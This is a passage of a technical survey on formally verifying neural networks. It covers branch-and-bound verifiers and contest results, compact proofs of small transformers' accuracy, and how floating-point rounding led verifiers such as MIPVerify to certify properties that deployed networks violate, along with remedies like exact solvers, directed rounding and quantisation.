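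*Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) explains that the verifier can split the input region instead of the units. Cutting the example's square into quarters lowers the bound from 3 to 2.5. Smaller pieces bring the bound arbitrarily close to 2, but it never reaches 2 because the second unit can still be either on or off in the piece at the corner x₁ = x₂ = 1. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as ACAS Xu. Halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values once would produce 2³⁰⁷² pieces, so splitting on units makes more sense for images.

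Wang and colleagues prove that their method is sound and complete. Each unstable unit is linear on either side of a split, so once the verifier has split every unstable unit, it no longer needs to relax any of them. The theorem assumes exact arithmetic, but α,β-CROWN computes in 32-bit or 64-bit floating point. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in 2026, say that it accounts for rounding when it runs on ordinary processors.

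### Why a failed proof is not a counterexample

The table shows what each method can conclude about four claims. The first three are true and the last is false.

| Claim | Intervals (bound 4) | Linear relaxation (bound 3) | Splitting on both units (bound 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| y is at most 3.5 | Unknown | Holds | Holds |
| y is at most 3 | Unknown | Holds | Holds |
| y is at most 2.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Holds |
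| y is at most 1.5 | Unknown | Unknown | Violated |

The linear relaxation gives an upper bound of 3, so it proves neither the true claim "at most 2.5" nor the false claim "at most 1.5". This failure doesn't show which claim is true. Running the network on an input where the relaxation reaches 3 shows whether that input is a counterexample. At one such input, x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, the network outputs 2, which disproves "at most 1.5" but not "at most 2.5".

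Many verifiers therefore search for counterexamples separately, using an attack that repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most reduces the margin. If the attack fails and the bounds are too loose to prove robustness, the verifier returns "unknown".

### Verified robust accuracy

To measure a classifier's overall robustness, researchers repeat the local robustness proof for many test images and report the *verified robust accuracy*, also called certified accuracy. This is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which the verifier proves that changing each pixel by up to ε cannot change the predicted class.

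The share of images verified as robust depends on the verifier as well as the network. Wang and colleagues compared several methods on one network for handwritten digits, using 200 images and pixel changes of up to 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. CROWN alone verified 1.0% of the images, and their branch-and-bound method verified 70.5%. An attack succeeded on enough of the others to show that the network is robust on at most 76.5%. CROWN alone therefore failed to verify most of the images on which the network is robust.

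The timeouts in a newer set of results have a similar effect. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six classifiers with a method designed to make them easier to verify, then ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, allowing 1,000 seconds per image. Ladner and colleagues give the results:

| Images and largest change per pixel | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timed out |
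|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Standard | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

A change of 2/255 is two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. At that distance, it is unclear from these results whether the wide or the standard CIFAR-10 network is more robust. The wide network looks less robust, but if every image whose check timed out were robust, it would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%.

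Training for robustness at larger distances also lowers accuracy. The networks trained for changes of 8/255 classify fewer than 60% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly, whereas classifiers trained only for accuracy get well over 90% right.

Verified robust accuracy guarantees nothing about images outside the test set. With 10,000 images, the sampling error is only about one percentage point, but that assumes new images come from the same source as the test images. Images taken with a different camera or in fog violate this assumption. The measure also leaves out changes larger than ε. Rotating a picture by a few degrees barely affects what a person sees in it, but can change many pixels by far more than 2/255. The measure doesn't detect wrong labels either. If a test image of a cat is labeled "dog" and the network robustly classifies it as "dog", the image counts as a success. The proofs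 apply to the theoretical network, so the deployed one could score lower.

### What verifiers could handle in 2025 and 2026

The table below gives the results of α,β-CROWN on five sets of image questions in the 2026 contest. ResNets are a common type of image network with connections that skip layers.

| Networks | Parameters | Questions | Holds | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
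| VGG-16, photographs | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNets, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| ResNet, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Traffic signs, mostly two-valued weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

The number of parameters doesn't reliably predict how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network here and the only one with no unresolved questions. Some of its questions allow changes to a single pixel and others to every pixel. A network of any size is easier to verify when little of its input can vary. Ladner and colleagues don't give the size of the changes, so the 18 proofs don't show that VGG-16 is robust to a useful degree.

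The ResNet questions are a better test of branch and bound because the α,β-CROWN team, which proposed them for the contest, removed images whose robustness CROWN alone could prove. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool that uses CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting, proved none of the CIFAR-100 properties, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. No tool proved any property of the traffic sign networks.

Transformers, the type of network behind language models, are much harder to verify. Their attention layers multiply quantities that all depend on the input and pass them through exponentials and divisions, and each of these operations needs its own relaxation. The vision transformers in the contest have two or three layers and about 1/2,000 as many parameters as VGG-16. The α,β-CROWN team, which also proposed these questions, replaced layer normalisation, a standard component, with a simpler one and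 allowed changes of only 1/255. Even so, α,β-CROWN left 77 of the 200 questions open. Another tool, ACT, answered "holds" to all 200, but this is weak evidence that they all hold. The α,β-CROWN team had already removed images on which an attack succeeded, and it warns that the remaining ones may not expose an unsound tool. The contest counted ten of ACT's answers to other questions as incorrect.

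So far, verifiers can handle only parts of language models. In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) verified components of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, one layer at a time. For each layer, they proved a limit on how much the output of a simpler, more readable network can differ from the layer's output over a region of possible inputs.

Even together, these proofs don't verify the whole model, because the regions come from sample runs on reworded sentences. A full proof would have to carry the original set of sentences through every earlier layer, and the bounds often become too loose. Ladner and Althoff propose verifying each block separately, then proving that everything leaving one block falls inside the region verified for the next. In one case, at layer 6 of GPT-2, the region they could handle was five times too small.

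The shape of the region matters too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines two attention heads, the parts of a transformer that relate words to each other, in the small language model BERT-tiny. The bounds for a box extending 0.002 in every direction around the input were too wide to distinguish the heads, but a region shaped to fit actual paraphrases gave bounds that could.

Where proofs don't scale, some tools give probabilistic guarantees. The verifier NNV and its successor n2v include a method based on *conformal prediction*. In outline, the tool runs the network on random inputs from the region, measures how widely the outputs spread, and computes a range that should contain the output for a new random input with, say, 99% probability. The method only needs to run the network, so it can handle much larger networks and input regions, but Kaulen and colleagues note that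 its guarantees are only probabilistic.

In the worked example, the claim "y is at most 1.99" is true for about 99.7% of the points in the square, so a 99% guarantee would be correct. That guarantee is much weaker than a proof for every point, because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and can pick x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, where the claim is false.

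## Small transformers: proving a lower bound on accuracy

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, proved without random sampling lower bounds on the share of all possible inputs that a network gets right. The networks are very small transformers whose task is to find the largest of four whole numbers.

### The task and the guarantee

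Each number lies between 0 and 63, so there are 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) possible lists. The network scores all 64 possible answers and outputs the highest-scoring one. It has a single attention head and about 8,300 weights, and it lacks the ReLU layers and layer normalisation of ordinary transformers. Gross and colleagues trained 151 of these networks from different random seeds. On average, they answer 99.92% of all lists correctly.

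The guarantee is a number b such that

(number of lists answered correctly) / 64⁴ ≥ b

A lower bound on accuracy covers every possible input, unlike local robustness. But it allows some wrong answers, about 840,000 for a bound of 95%, so it is not a property in the sense used so far.

In *40*, a podcast interview with Gross, Filan (2025) pointed out that average accuracy is the wrong measure if the worry is a rare but very bad failure. Gross replied that the proofs bound the result separately for different groups of inputs. The same method can therefore give some groups more weight, or require that there be no failures at all, though the resulting bounds might be much worse.

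### A theorem and a program run

Each proof has two parts:

1. **A theorem about a bounding program.** The program takes a network's weights and returns a number. The theorem states that, for any weights, this number is no higher than the network's true accuracy.
2. **A run of the program** on the weights of one trained network, which produces b.

The same theorem therefore applies to all 151 networks, and a badly trained network would get a low b. Gross and colleagues wrote the programs in PyTorch and proved the theorems on paper. Gross said in the interview that they could have used an interactive theorem prover instead.

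The theorem is about real numbers, but the program runs in 32-bit floating point. Gross and colleagues explain in an appendix that a full proof would need a limit ε on the rounding error in the program's result and a limit ε′ on the difference in accuracy between the theoretical and deployed networks. The deployed network's accuracy would then be at least b − ε − ε′. They leave both limits to future work.

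Rounding in the deployed network probably matters less here than for local robustness. A single changed answer can violate a local robustness property, but it lowers average accuracy by only one part in 16.8 million. Rounding could lower accuracy substantially only if the top two scores were almost tied on many lists.

### How the networks find the largest number

The simplest bounding program runs the network on every list and counts the correct answers. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy and takes about a minute, but each extra number in the list multiplies the work by at least 64.

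A cheaper program has to use facts about how the network works. Finding such facts by studying the weights is called mechanistic interpretability. Gross and colleagues did this for one network, then confirmed that the other 150 work in the same way:

- **Larger numbers get more weight.** The attention head scores each number in the list and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The score rises by about 1.24 per step, and the weights depend exponentially on the scores, so each number gets about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it.
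- **The head copies.** Each number mainly raises the score of the answer equal to itself. This fails for roughly the seven smallest numbers, but only about 0.01% of lists contain nothing larger.
- **Other effects are small.** The order of the list hardly matters. Neither does the direct path, which carries the last number to the output without passing through the head.

For example, in the list 3, 20, 50, 49, the number 50 gets about 77% of the weight and 49 gets nearly all the rest, so the network should output 50.

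### Checking fewer lists

The first shortcut uses the fact that the head computes a weighted average. Ignore the order of the list for a moment, and take one wrong answer, say 49. Whether it beats 50 depends on the sign of a sum in which each number in the list has its own term. The wrong answer loses if the sum is negative. Let A be the terms for 50 and 49 together, and let x₃ and x₂₀ be the terms for 3 and 20. Then:

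1. If the wrong answer loses on 3, 3, 50, 49, then A + 2x₃ < 0.
2. If it loses on 20, 20, 50, 49, then A + 2x₂₀ < 0.
3. Averaging the two gives A + x₃ + x₂₀ < 0, so it also loses on 3, 20, 50, 49.

The program therefore needs to check only lists with at most three different values: the largest number, the last number and one other. It also assumes that the order of the numbers has the worst possible effect. This leaves about 179,000 cases instead of 16.8 million. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof because the amount of computation grows with the cube of the number of possible values.

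The sub-cubic proofs avoid looping over all combinations of three values by treating all numbers far enough below the largest as one group and assuming the worst about the group. This doesn't work when the two largest numbers are close together. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, copying usually gives the right answer a lead of at least 7 points, while another number can add about 43 points to a wrong answer. If that number is one step below the largest, its smaller weight reduces the 43 points to about 13, which can still exceed the lead. If it is three steps below, only about 1 point remains. The program counts lists without a big enough gap as wrong, and these make up about 6.9% of all lists.

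The bound can loosen more when worst cases are taken separately, which also makes interval bounds loose. Suppose one effect equals y and another equals −y, where y is a number in the list. Their sum is always 0, but minimising each separately gives 0 − 63 = −63. Gross and colleagues reduce this problem by moving the average effect of y from one term to the other before minimising.

### Cost and tightness

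The table gives averages over 151 networks for lists of four numbers and another 151 for lists of 20. Operation counts are estimates, rounded to the nearest power of two.

| Proof | Operations (4 numbers) | Proved accuracy | Operations (20 numbers) | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% | 2¹⁴⁸ | Not feasible |
| Cubic | 2²⁵ | 95.3% | 2²⁹ | 88.4% |
| Sub-cubic | 2²¹ | 70.2% | 2²⁴ | 56.1% |
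| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% | 2²⁴ | 48.6% |
| Sub-cubic, cheapest treatment of attention | 2²¹ | 31.6% | 2²⁴ | 32.2% |

For lists of four, the cubic proof takes about one four-millionth of the computation that brute force does, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. With that little computation, brute force could check only about four lists. For lists of 20, the cubic proof takes less than two minutes, while brute force would need about 2⁷⁰ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

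The case for the shortest proofs is weaker. The way of handling attention that needs the least computation cuts the guaranteed accuracy by more than half, and in a model this small it saves too little computation to show up in the rounded figures. However, the computation it needs should grow more slowly as networks get larger. All these computation figures are for checking a proof and exclude the work of studying the network to find it.

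### Why small errors add up

The attention scores come from multiplying four matrices. The product has one dominant pattern, in which larger numbers score higher. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied most closely, this pattern is about 620 times as strong as the next, and moving up by one number raises the score by about 7 points on the scale of the table below. A short proof computes the strongest patterns exactly and bounds how much the rest could change the difference between two numbers' scores.

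| How the program treats the remainder | Limit | Equivalent in steps |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies all four matrices (exact) | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Multiplies some of them and bounds the rest | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Multiplies the largest factor by which each matrix can stretch a vector | 43 | 6 |
| Bounds the matrices one after another, in time proportional to their size | 97 | 14 |
| Multiplies the overall sizes of the matrices (Frobenius norms) | 2,732 | 400 |

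With a limit of 97, the program can prove that the larger of two numbers gets more weight only if they are at least about 14 apart. When Gross and colleagues switched to this way of bounding attention, the proved accuracy fell from 67.5% to 31.6%.

The limits are so loose because they have to cover the worst case, in which each matrix passes on its error in exactly the direction that the next one amplifies most. In practice the errors mostly cancel. When Gross and colleagues replaced the remainders with random numbers, the true value was about 1.3, not far from the 1.85 they had measured. But a proof has to hold even if the errors aren't random, and nobody has found a way to show, without a lot of computation, that these cancel.

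Gross said in the interview that he had seen no fundamental obstacle to scaling up. One project he was advising tried to fine-tune networks to contain less of this noise. Another option is to replace the worst-case guarantee with a heuristic one about typical behaviour. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which funded the study, is working on mathematical explanations of networks as a route to verification. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes this work.

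### Does a short proof show understanding?

Gross and colleagues argue that shorter proofs require and provide understanding of the network. They measure what a proof leaves unexplained roughly by counting the values the program has to look up case by case. This count falls from about a billion for brute force to 16,000 for the cubic proof and 4,000 to 8,000 for the sub-cubic ones. The drop is weak evidence for their claim, because a program that looks up fewer values will almost inevitably need less computation.

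A better test compares different networks under the same type of proof. The sub-cubic proofs rely on the dominant attention pattern, and the bounds tend to be tighter for networks that follow this pattern more closely. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, how closely a network follows the pattern explains 41% of the variation in tightness. Gross and colleagues concede that the proofs gave them no qualitatively new insights.

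Gross said that the project began as a search for proofs and turned into a way of grading explanations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) also treats it as a way of grading them, measuring an explanation's accuracy by the tightness of the bound and its simplicity by the length of the proof. But the grade can be hard to interpret, because a loose bound may mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody has found a way to turn a good explanation into a short proof.

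### Follow-up work

The second possibility seems to apply to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which studied networks that add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 59. Unlike the earlier networks, these have a layer of 512 ReLU units. Yip and colleagues found that the layer approximates an integral, the area under a curve, by adding up the areas of rectangles, one for each unit. The curve's slope is at most 2, so a rectangle's height is wrong by at most twice the distance from the point where it meets the curve. This bounds the error without running the network on any input.

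In the main network, the proved limit on the error was 48% to 70% of the integral's typical size, while the true error was 3% to 5%. The explanation is evidently good, but the limit is 10 to 16 times the true error, partly because it can't account for errors that cancel between neighbouring rectangles. It also applies only to this layer's calculation, so it doesn't bound the accuracy of the network's answers.

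Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the method to networks that learn group operations, a generalisation of addition, in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024). *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) reports that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound for the same length of proof.

All these proofs were written by hand for one kind of network and one task. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists it as an open question whether verification methods for such toy models can scale to the most advanced systems. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a way to automate the work using a crosscoder, a second network that learns to describe the activity in all of a model's layers as a combination of a few "features". The proof treats this description as a simplified model and limits how far the real one can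 depart from it:

error after layer l ≤ K × (error after the previous layer) + new error in layer l

K is the largest factor by which layer l can magnify a difference. If K were 10 in each of four layers, an initial error of 0.01 could grow to 100, even with no new errors. Much of the new error arises when several features affect the same unit at once. Training the crosscoder to avoid this raised the strongest feature's average share of a unit's input from 30% to 60%, and the crosscoder still reproduced the model's activity almost as well.

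The experiments used a story-writing language model with 33 million parameters, about 4,000 times as many as the networks that find the largest number. The method gave meaningful bounds within single layers of this model, but for the whole model the errors were too large for the bound to guarantee anything.

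## A complete verifier that rounding led astray

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) presented MIPVerify, a complete verifier for ReLU networks built at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. With exact arithmetic and enough time, it would answer every robustness question correctly. Three years later, two other researchers at the same institute found images that violated properties MIPVerify had reported as true.

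### How MIPVerify encodes a network

A *mixed-integer linear program* (MILP) is a set of linear equations and inequalities, usually with a quantity to minimise, in which some variables must be whole numbers. As with Reluplex, every condition except the ReLUs is linear, so only the ReLUs need whole-number variables.

Suppose a unit's incoming sum z lies between l and u, with l below 0 and u above 0. MIPVerify gives the unit a yes/no variable a, which is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, and describes its output y with four inequalities:

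- y ≥ 0
- y ≥ z
- y ≤ u · a
- y ≤ z − l(1 − a)

If a = 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0, and the second then requires z to be at most 0. The fourth becomes y ≤ z − l, which is true anyway. If a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal z, and the first requires z to be at least 0. So the inequalities allow exactly what ReLU does.

The encoding is closely related to the linear relaxation described earlier. If l = −2, u = 2 and a can be any number from 0 to 1, the last two inequalities become y ≤ 2a and y ≤ z + 2 − 2a. Adding them and dividing by 2 gives y ≤ (z + 2)/2, which is the upper line that the relaxation uses for a unit with these bounds.

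A MILP solver starts from this relaxed problem and applies branch and bound, splitting into a = 0 and a = 1 wherever the solution has a fractional a. It discards any branch that has no solution or whose lower bound shows that it can't improve on the best solution found so far. The method is complete in theory because there are finitely many units to split on, so the solver eventually finds the original class's smallest lead anywhere in the region. If that lead is negative, the input that produces it is a counterexample.

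The argument holds only if the limits l and u are valid. Gokavarapu (2025) states this condition in proving that the encoding is exact, in *Proof-Carrying PWL Verification for ReLU Networks*. If rounding makes u slightly too small, the third inequality excludes an output that the unit can produce, and a counterexample can disappear from the problem.

Tight bounds also make MIPVerify fast. It computes interval bounds first and solves linear programs for tighter ones only for units that might still be unstable. In one network for the handwritten digits of MNIST, only about 121 of the 4,804 units were unstable for a typical image, so the others needed no yes/no variable. Tjeng and colleagues settled all 10,000 test images for this network. With changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, 4.38% had a counterexample and the rest were robust. A strong attack had found counterexamples for only 4.11%. MIPVerify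 was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex. On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 units, it ran out of time on 0.31% of images.

### What the solver computes

MIPVerify passes its problems to Gurobi, a commercial solver that works in double precision. *Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (Hoen and Gleixner, 2024) explains that nearly all MILP solvers use floating-point numbers for speed and need tolerances because rounding errors accumulate. These tolerances let a solver accept a solution that violates a constraint by a tiny amount and treat an almost whole number as whole.

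These small tolerances can cause larger errors. If a solver treats a = 0.000001 as 0 and u is 1,000, the third inequality lets a unit that is supposedly off output 0.001. Because this adds behaviour that the network doesn't have, it tends to produce false counterexamples, which anyone can expose by running the network. Missing a real counterexample is worse for verification. If rounding makes the lower bound for a branch slightly too high, the solver may discard the branch that contains the counterexample, and MIPVerify then reports "holds".

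Hoen and Gleixner looked for such mistakes in SCIP, an academic solver, by using exact arithmetic to recheck its decisions to close branches. They tested it on 57 easy problems and 50 numerically difficult ones. The vast majority of the decisions were correct, and when errors occurred they usually affected fewer than ten branches. This is reassuring for most uses of these solvers, but a single wrongly discarded branch can make a verifier report a false property as true.

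Even a perfect solver would leave part of the problem unsolved, because the deployed network also rounds. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) makes this point for a different kind of certificate, arguing that rounding has to be accounted for in both the network and the certifier.

### 82 broken guarantees

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) tested whether these errors matter in practice. They trained two small networks to be robust, one for MNIST and one for CIFAR-10. MIPVerify could prove robustness for 94.63% of the MNIST images against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, and for 44.73% of the CIFAR-10 images against changes of up to 2/255. Jia and Rinard then picked 32 provably robust images at random from each set.

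Jia and Rinard kept the weights fixed and ran each network with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. All five compute the same function in exact arithmetic. Running 32 images from each of two datasets with each implementation gave 320 cases.

In each case, they adjusted the brightness of the image until the network was only just robust around it, according to MIPVerify. Then they looked within the permitted distance for a second image that the program put in a different class. They found one in 82 cases:

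| How the program computes convolutions | MNIST (of 32) | CIFAR-10 (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary processor, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| Ordinary processor, PyTorch's default | 3 | 12 |
| Graphics processor, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| Graphics processor, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| Graphics processor, Winograd | 7 | 25 |
| Total (of 160) | 16 | 66 |

Winograd convolution, a faster method with larger rounding errors, accounts for 32 of the 82. No implementation was safe on either dataset.

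Jia and Rinard deliberately moved each image to where a proof was most likely to fail, so the result does not mean that a quarter of MIPVerify's proofs are wrong. But in many of the 238 unsuccessful cases, MIPVerify ran out of time before they could move the image close enough to that point, so the count probably understates how often a borderline proof can be broken.

The experiment also doesn't show what made each certificate false. The theoretical network may have satisfied the property while the program violated it, which would be an execution mistake. Or rounding in the solver may have hidden an error in the model.

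### Why borderline images are vulnerable

Jia and Rinard prove that borderline images exist for practically any network. The argument goes like this:

1. For any image, let m be the smallest lead that a given class has anywhere in the permitted region around it. The network is robust there if m is positive.
2. If the image changes gradually, m changes gradually too, without jumps.
3. Some images have a positive m, and any image that the network puts in another class has a negative one. On the way from one to the other, m must pass through every value in between, including 0.0000001.

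At that point the property is true of the theoretical network, and a complete verifier should verify it. But somewhere in the region the correct class is ahead by only 0.0000001, and the program's rounding error can easily be larger than that. As the first section explained, a proof carries over to the deployed network if the lead exceeds twice the largest rounding error, but a complete verifier accepts any positive lead.

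Rounding errors also vary irregularly from one input to the next. When Jia and Rinard changed a single pixel by up to a millionth, the scores fluctuated, although no ReLU unit switched on or off. In exact arithmetic, the scores would have followed a straight line. A borderline region therefore contains a huge number of almost identical images with different rounding errors, and the search needs to find only one that the program misclassifies. In 35 cases, the lead the program computed at the most vulnerable image MIPVerify found was below 0.00000083, and the search succeeded in all 35. In 18 of these, the program already misclassified that image.

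An ordinary photograph is unlikely to fall this close to the boundary by chance, so the weakness matters mainly when an attacker can choose the system's inputs.

### Looser bounds helped, up to a point

Jia and Rinard also ran CROWN, the linear relaxation described earlier, on the MNIST images. It proved robustness for 29 of the 32 originals but for none of the borderline versions, while MIPVerify reported all 64 as robust. CROWN's bounds underestimate the lead, so in practice it can prove robustness only when the true lead is somewhat above zero. This made it miss three proofs on the original images, but also kept it from giving false proofs on the borderline ones.

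This protection is accidental, because nothing in the method ensures that the margin exceeds the rounding error. Jia and Rinard showed this with a small network. CROWN merges layers whose units are always on into a single calculation, whereas the deployed program computes them one at a time, so the two round differently. Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights so that this difference decided the output. CROWN reported the network as robust, but all five implementations produced counterexamples. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, likewise designed networks that misled MIPVerify with each of three solvers.

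These attacks require control over the weights, which is realistic when a company uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an outside supplier.

### A safety margin

The obvious remedy is to prove slightly more than needed. A developer could verify a network for changes of up to 0.1 and claim robustness only up to 0.09999, or could require the winning class to lead by a minimum margin.

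Jia and Rinard reject this because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. Making the region slightly smaller helps only if the scores are sensitive enough to the pixels. If a change of 0.00001 in every pixel moves the lead by less than the rounding error, the margin is too small. A network can also meet any fixed minimum lead without being safer, because multiplying its final scores by ten million, for example, multiplies the lead and the rounding error alike. Jia and Rinard point out that an attacker could spread this multiplication over several layers to make it less conspicuous.

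They object to margins picked by guesswork. A margin based on proved limits on the rounding error in both the solver and the network would be sound.

### Exact solvers

Another option is to solve the MILP with fractions instead of floating-point numbers. The weights can be converted exactly, since every floating-point number equals a fraction. In 2020, Jia and Rinard expected solving it this way to be too slow, and noted that no neural network verifier computed the limits l and u exactly either.

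Exact solvers have since become easier to use. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 10.0* (Hojny, Besançon and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version of SCIP with an exact mode. This mode still does much of its work in floating point, but it rounds in the safe direction and uses fractions where necessary. It can also record its steps for an independent program to check, although the record omits most of the simplifications SCIP makes before it starts to split the problem. On a standard set of problems, with two hours for each, the exact mode solved 161 and the default mode 342, and the exact mode was about ten times slower overall. With the same features switched on in both modes, it was only three or four times slower, so part of the gap may close.

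Fractions are slow partly because their numerators and denominators grow during the calculation. *Verified Linear Programming via Tolerance-Aware Precision Boosting* (2026) discusses solvers that avoid most of this slowdown by finding an answer in floating point and using fractions only to check it. Gokavarapu proposes the same approach for neural networks. The solver need not be trusted, as long as it supplies multipliers that yield a contradiction.

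The example network from the section on image classifiers shows how this works. With both of its units on, y = 2x₁, and x₁ is at most 1. To refute a counterexample with y ≥ 2.5, take these three inequalities:

- y − 2x₁ ≤ 0
- x₁ ≤ 1
- −y ≤ −2.5

Adding the first constraint, twice the second, and the third gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. A checker only has to multiply and add a few fractions to confirm this, no matter how the solver found the multipliers 1, 2 and 1.

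Even so, an exact solver proves facts about the theoretical network. Jia and Rinard note that such a proof would apply only to a program that also computed the network exactly, and they knew of no deep learning library that offered exact computation.

A verifier could instead reproduce the program's rounding exactly, but so far this is very slow. In Manino and colleagues' tests on 912 pieces of network code, the software verifier ESBMC in its basic configuration gave no wrong answers but settled only 162 cases. It ran out of time or memory on the other 750.

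### Directed rounding

*Directed rounding* is a way to be safe with less computation. The verifier keeps a lower and an upper limit for every quantity, and always rounds the lower limit down and the upper limit up. In double precision, 2⁵³ + 1 becomes the range from 2⁵³ to 2⁵³ + 2. Subtracting 2⁵³ leaves the range from 0 to 2, which contains the true answer, 1.

Jia and Rinard considered this more practical than exact arithmetic, but warned that the analysis must match how the program computes. For example, a verifier that evaluates 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gets a range of exactly 1, whereas a program that adds the 1 first returns 0. A Winograd convolution or a shorter number format could also invalidate the result. They suggested specifying which implementations each sound verifier's answers cover.

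Murray lists a 2024 verifier by Shifu Yang and colleagues among the few that don't assume real arithmetic. It combines MILP with floating-point soundness. *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Tsao and Talbot, presents JET, a solver that uses directed rounding on both ordinary and graphics processors. PyRAT can use directed rounding only on ordinary processors, because PyTorch offers no control over rounding on graphics processors. JET also works without yes/no variables, treating ReLU directly as a maximum and splitting the input region.

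Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four other verifiers on nine questions from a VNN-COMP benchmark designed to catch wrong answers. They allowed five minutes per question and switched off the attacks that some verifiers use to find counterexamples. α,β-CROWN wrongly returned "holds" on two questions that have counterexamples when run on an ordinary processor, and made one of these errors again on a graphics processor. PyRAT made the same two errors on a graphics processor. α,β-CROWN had made no errors on this benchmark in the 2025 contest, when its attacks were on, so the attacks may sometimes hide an unsound proof method.

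Tsao and Talbot blame rounding, which is plausible, but the comparison doesn't rule out ordinary bugs. Their separate example of an inaccurate answer from Gurobi is weak evidence, because the error is a few units in the fourteenth decimal place, on a problem with sines and cosines that MIPVerify would never generate.

JET gave no wrong answers. It found two counterexamples and timed out on the other seven questions, never answering "holds", so there were no JET proofs to check for errors. The case for its soundness therefore rests on its design. PyRAT's sound mode did little better, with one proof and eight timeouts.

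### Quantised networks

The last remedy changes the network instead of the verifier. Suppose every value entering a layer is a multiple of a step s₀, and every weight is a multiple of s₁. Then every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀s₁. If the program's error is always less than half of s₀s₁, rounding its result to the nearest multiple of that product recovers the exact answer.

For example, let s₀s₁ be 1/256, or about 0.0039, and suppose the program's error never exceeds 0.001. If it returns 0.5009, the exact value must be 0.5, because the neighbouring multiples of s₀s₁ are too far away. The error limit can be very loose, and any convolution method will work as long as it stays within that limit. Networks that use only integers avoid the problem more directly, provided that no number overflows.

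In *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, Mistry, Saha and Biswas apply this idea to processors that support only integer arithmetic. Their MILP encodes the quantised network's computation bit by bit, so the verified network can match the deployed one. This accounts for rounding in the network but not in the solver, which would still need exact or safely rounded arithmetic to rule out wrongly discarding a branch.

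Rane's tests showed that quantisation can also change a network's decisions, so a developer who quantises a network has to verify the quantised version itself.

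## One network in several computing environments

A verifier whose own arithmetic is correct can still certify a property that the deployed network violates. The same weights may run on an ordinary processor in one product and a graphics processor in another, with different number formats and summation orders. Szász and colleagues call these conditions the *environment*. They argue that no state-of-the-art verifier they know of can guarantee the safety of a deployed network, because the environment can change the network's output.

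### Two verification problems

Take local robustness, and let m be the original class's lead over its closest rival. A verifier could try to solve either of two problems:

| | Theoretical network | Deployed network |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | m(x) > 0 for every input x in the region | m(x, e) > 0 for every input x in the region and every way e in which the environment might carry out the calculation |
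| Arithmetic | Exact | Rounded |
| Outputs for one input | One | Possibly several |

The same input can produce different outputs because some programs do not fix the order in which they add numbers. If each thread on a graphics processor adds its part of a sum to the total as soon as it finishes, the order can change from one run to the next on the same machine.

A verifier is *theoretically sound* if its bounds always contain the exact output, even though the verifier itself computes in floating point. It is *practically sound* if its bounds contain every output that the deployed network can produce. Neither kind of soundness implies the other, but the usual failure is that the bounds contain the exact output and miss one that the deployed network can produce.

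### A sum of three numbers

The sum 2⁵³ + 1 + 1 is enough to separate the two. As the first section explained, a double-precision machine can't store 2⁵³ + 1 and rounds it to 2⁵³. A machine that adds from left to right therefore loses each 1 in turn and returns 2⁵³. A machine that adds the two ones first gets 2, and then 2⁵³ + 2, which it can store exactly. Szász (2025), in *On the Challenges of Sound Verification of Neural Networks*, compares these results with the bounds from interval analysis with directed rounding:

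| Order | Machine's result | Exact value | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
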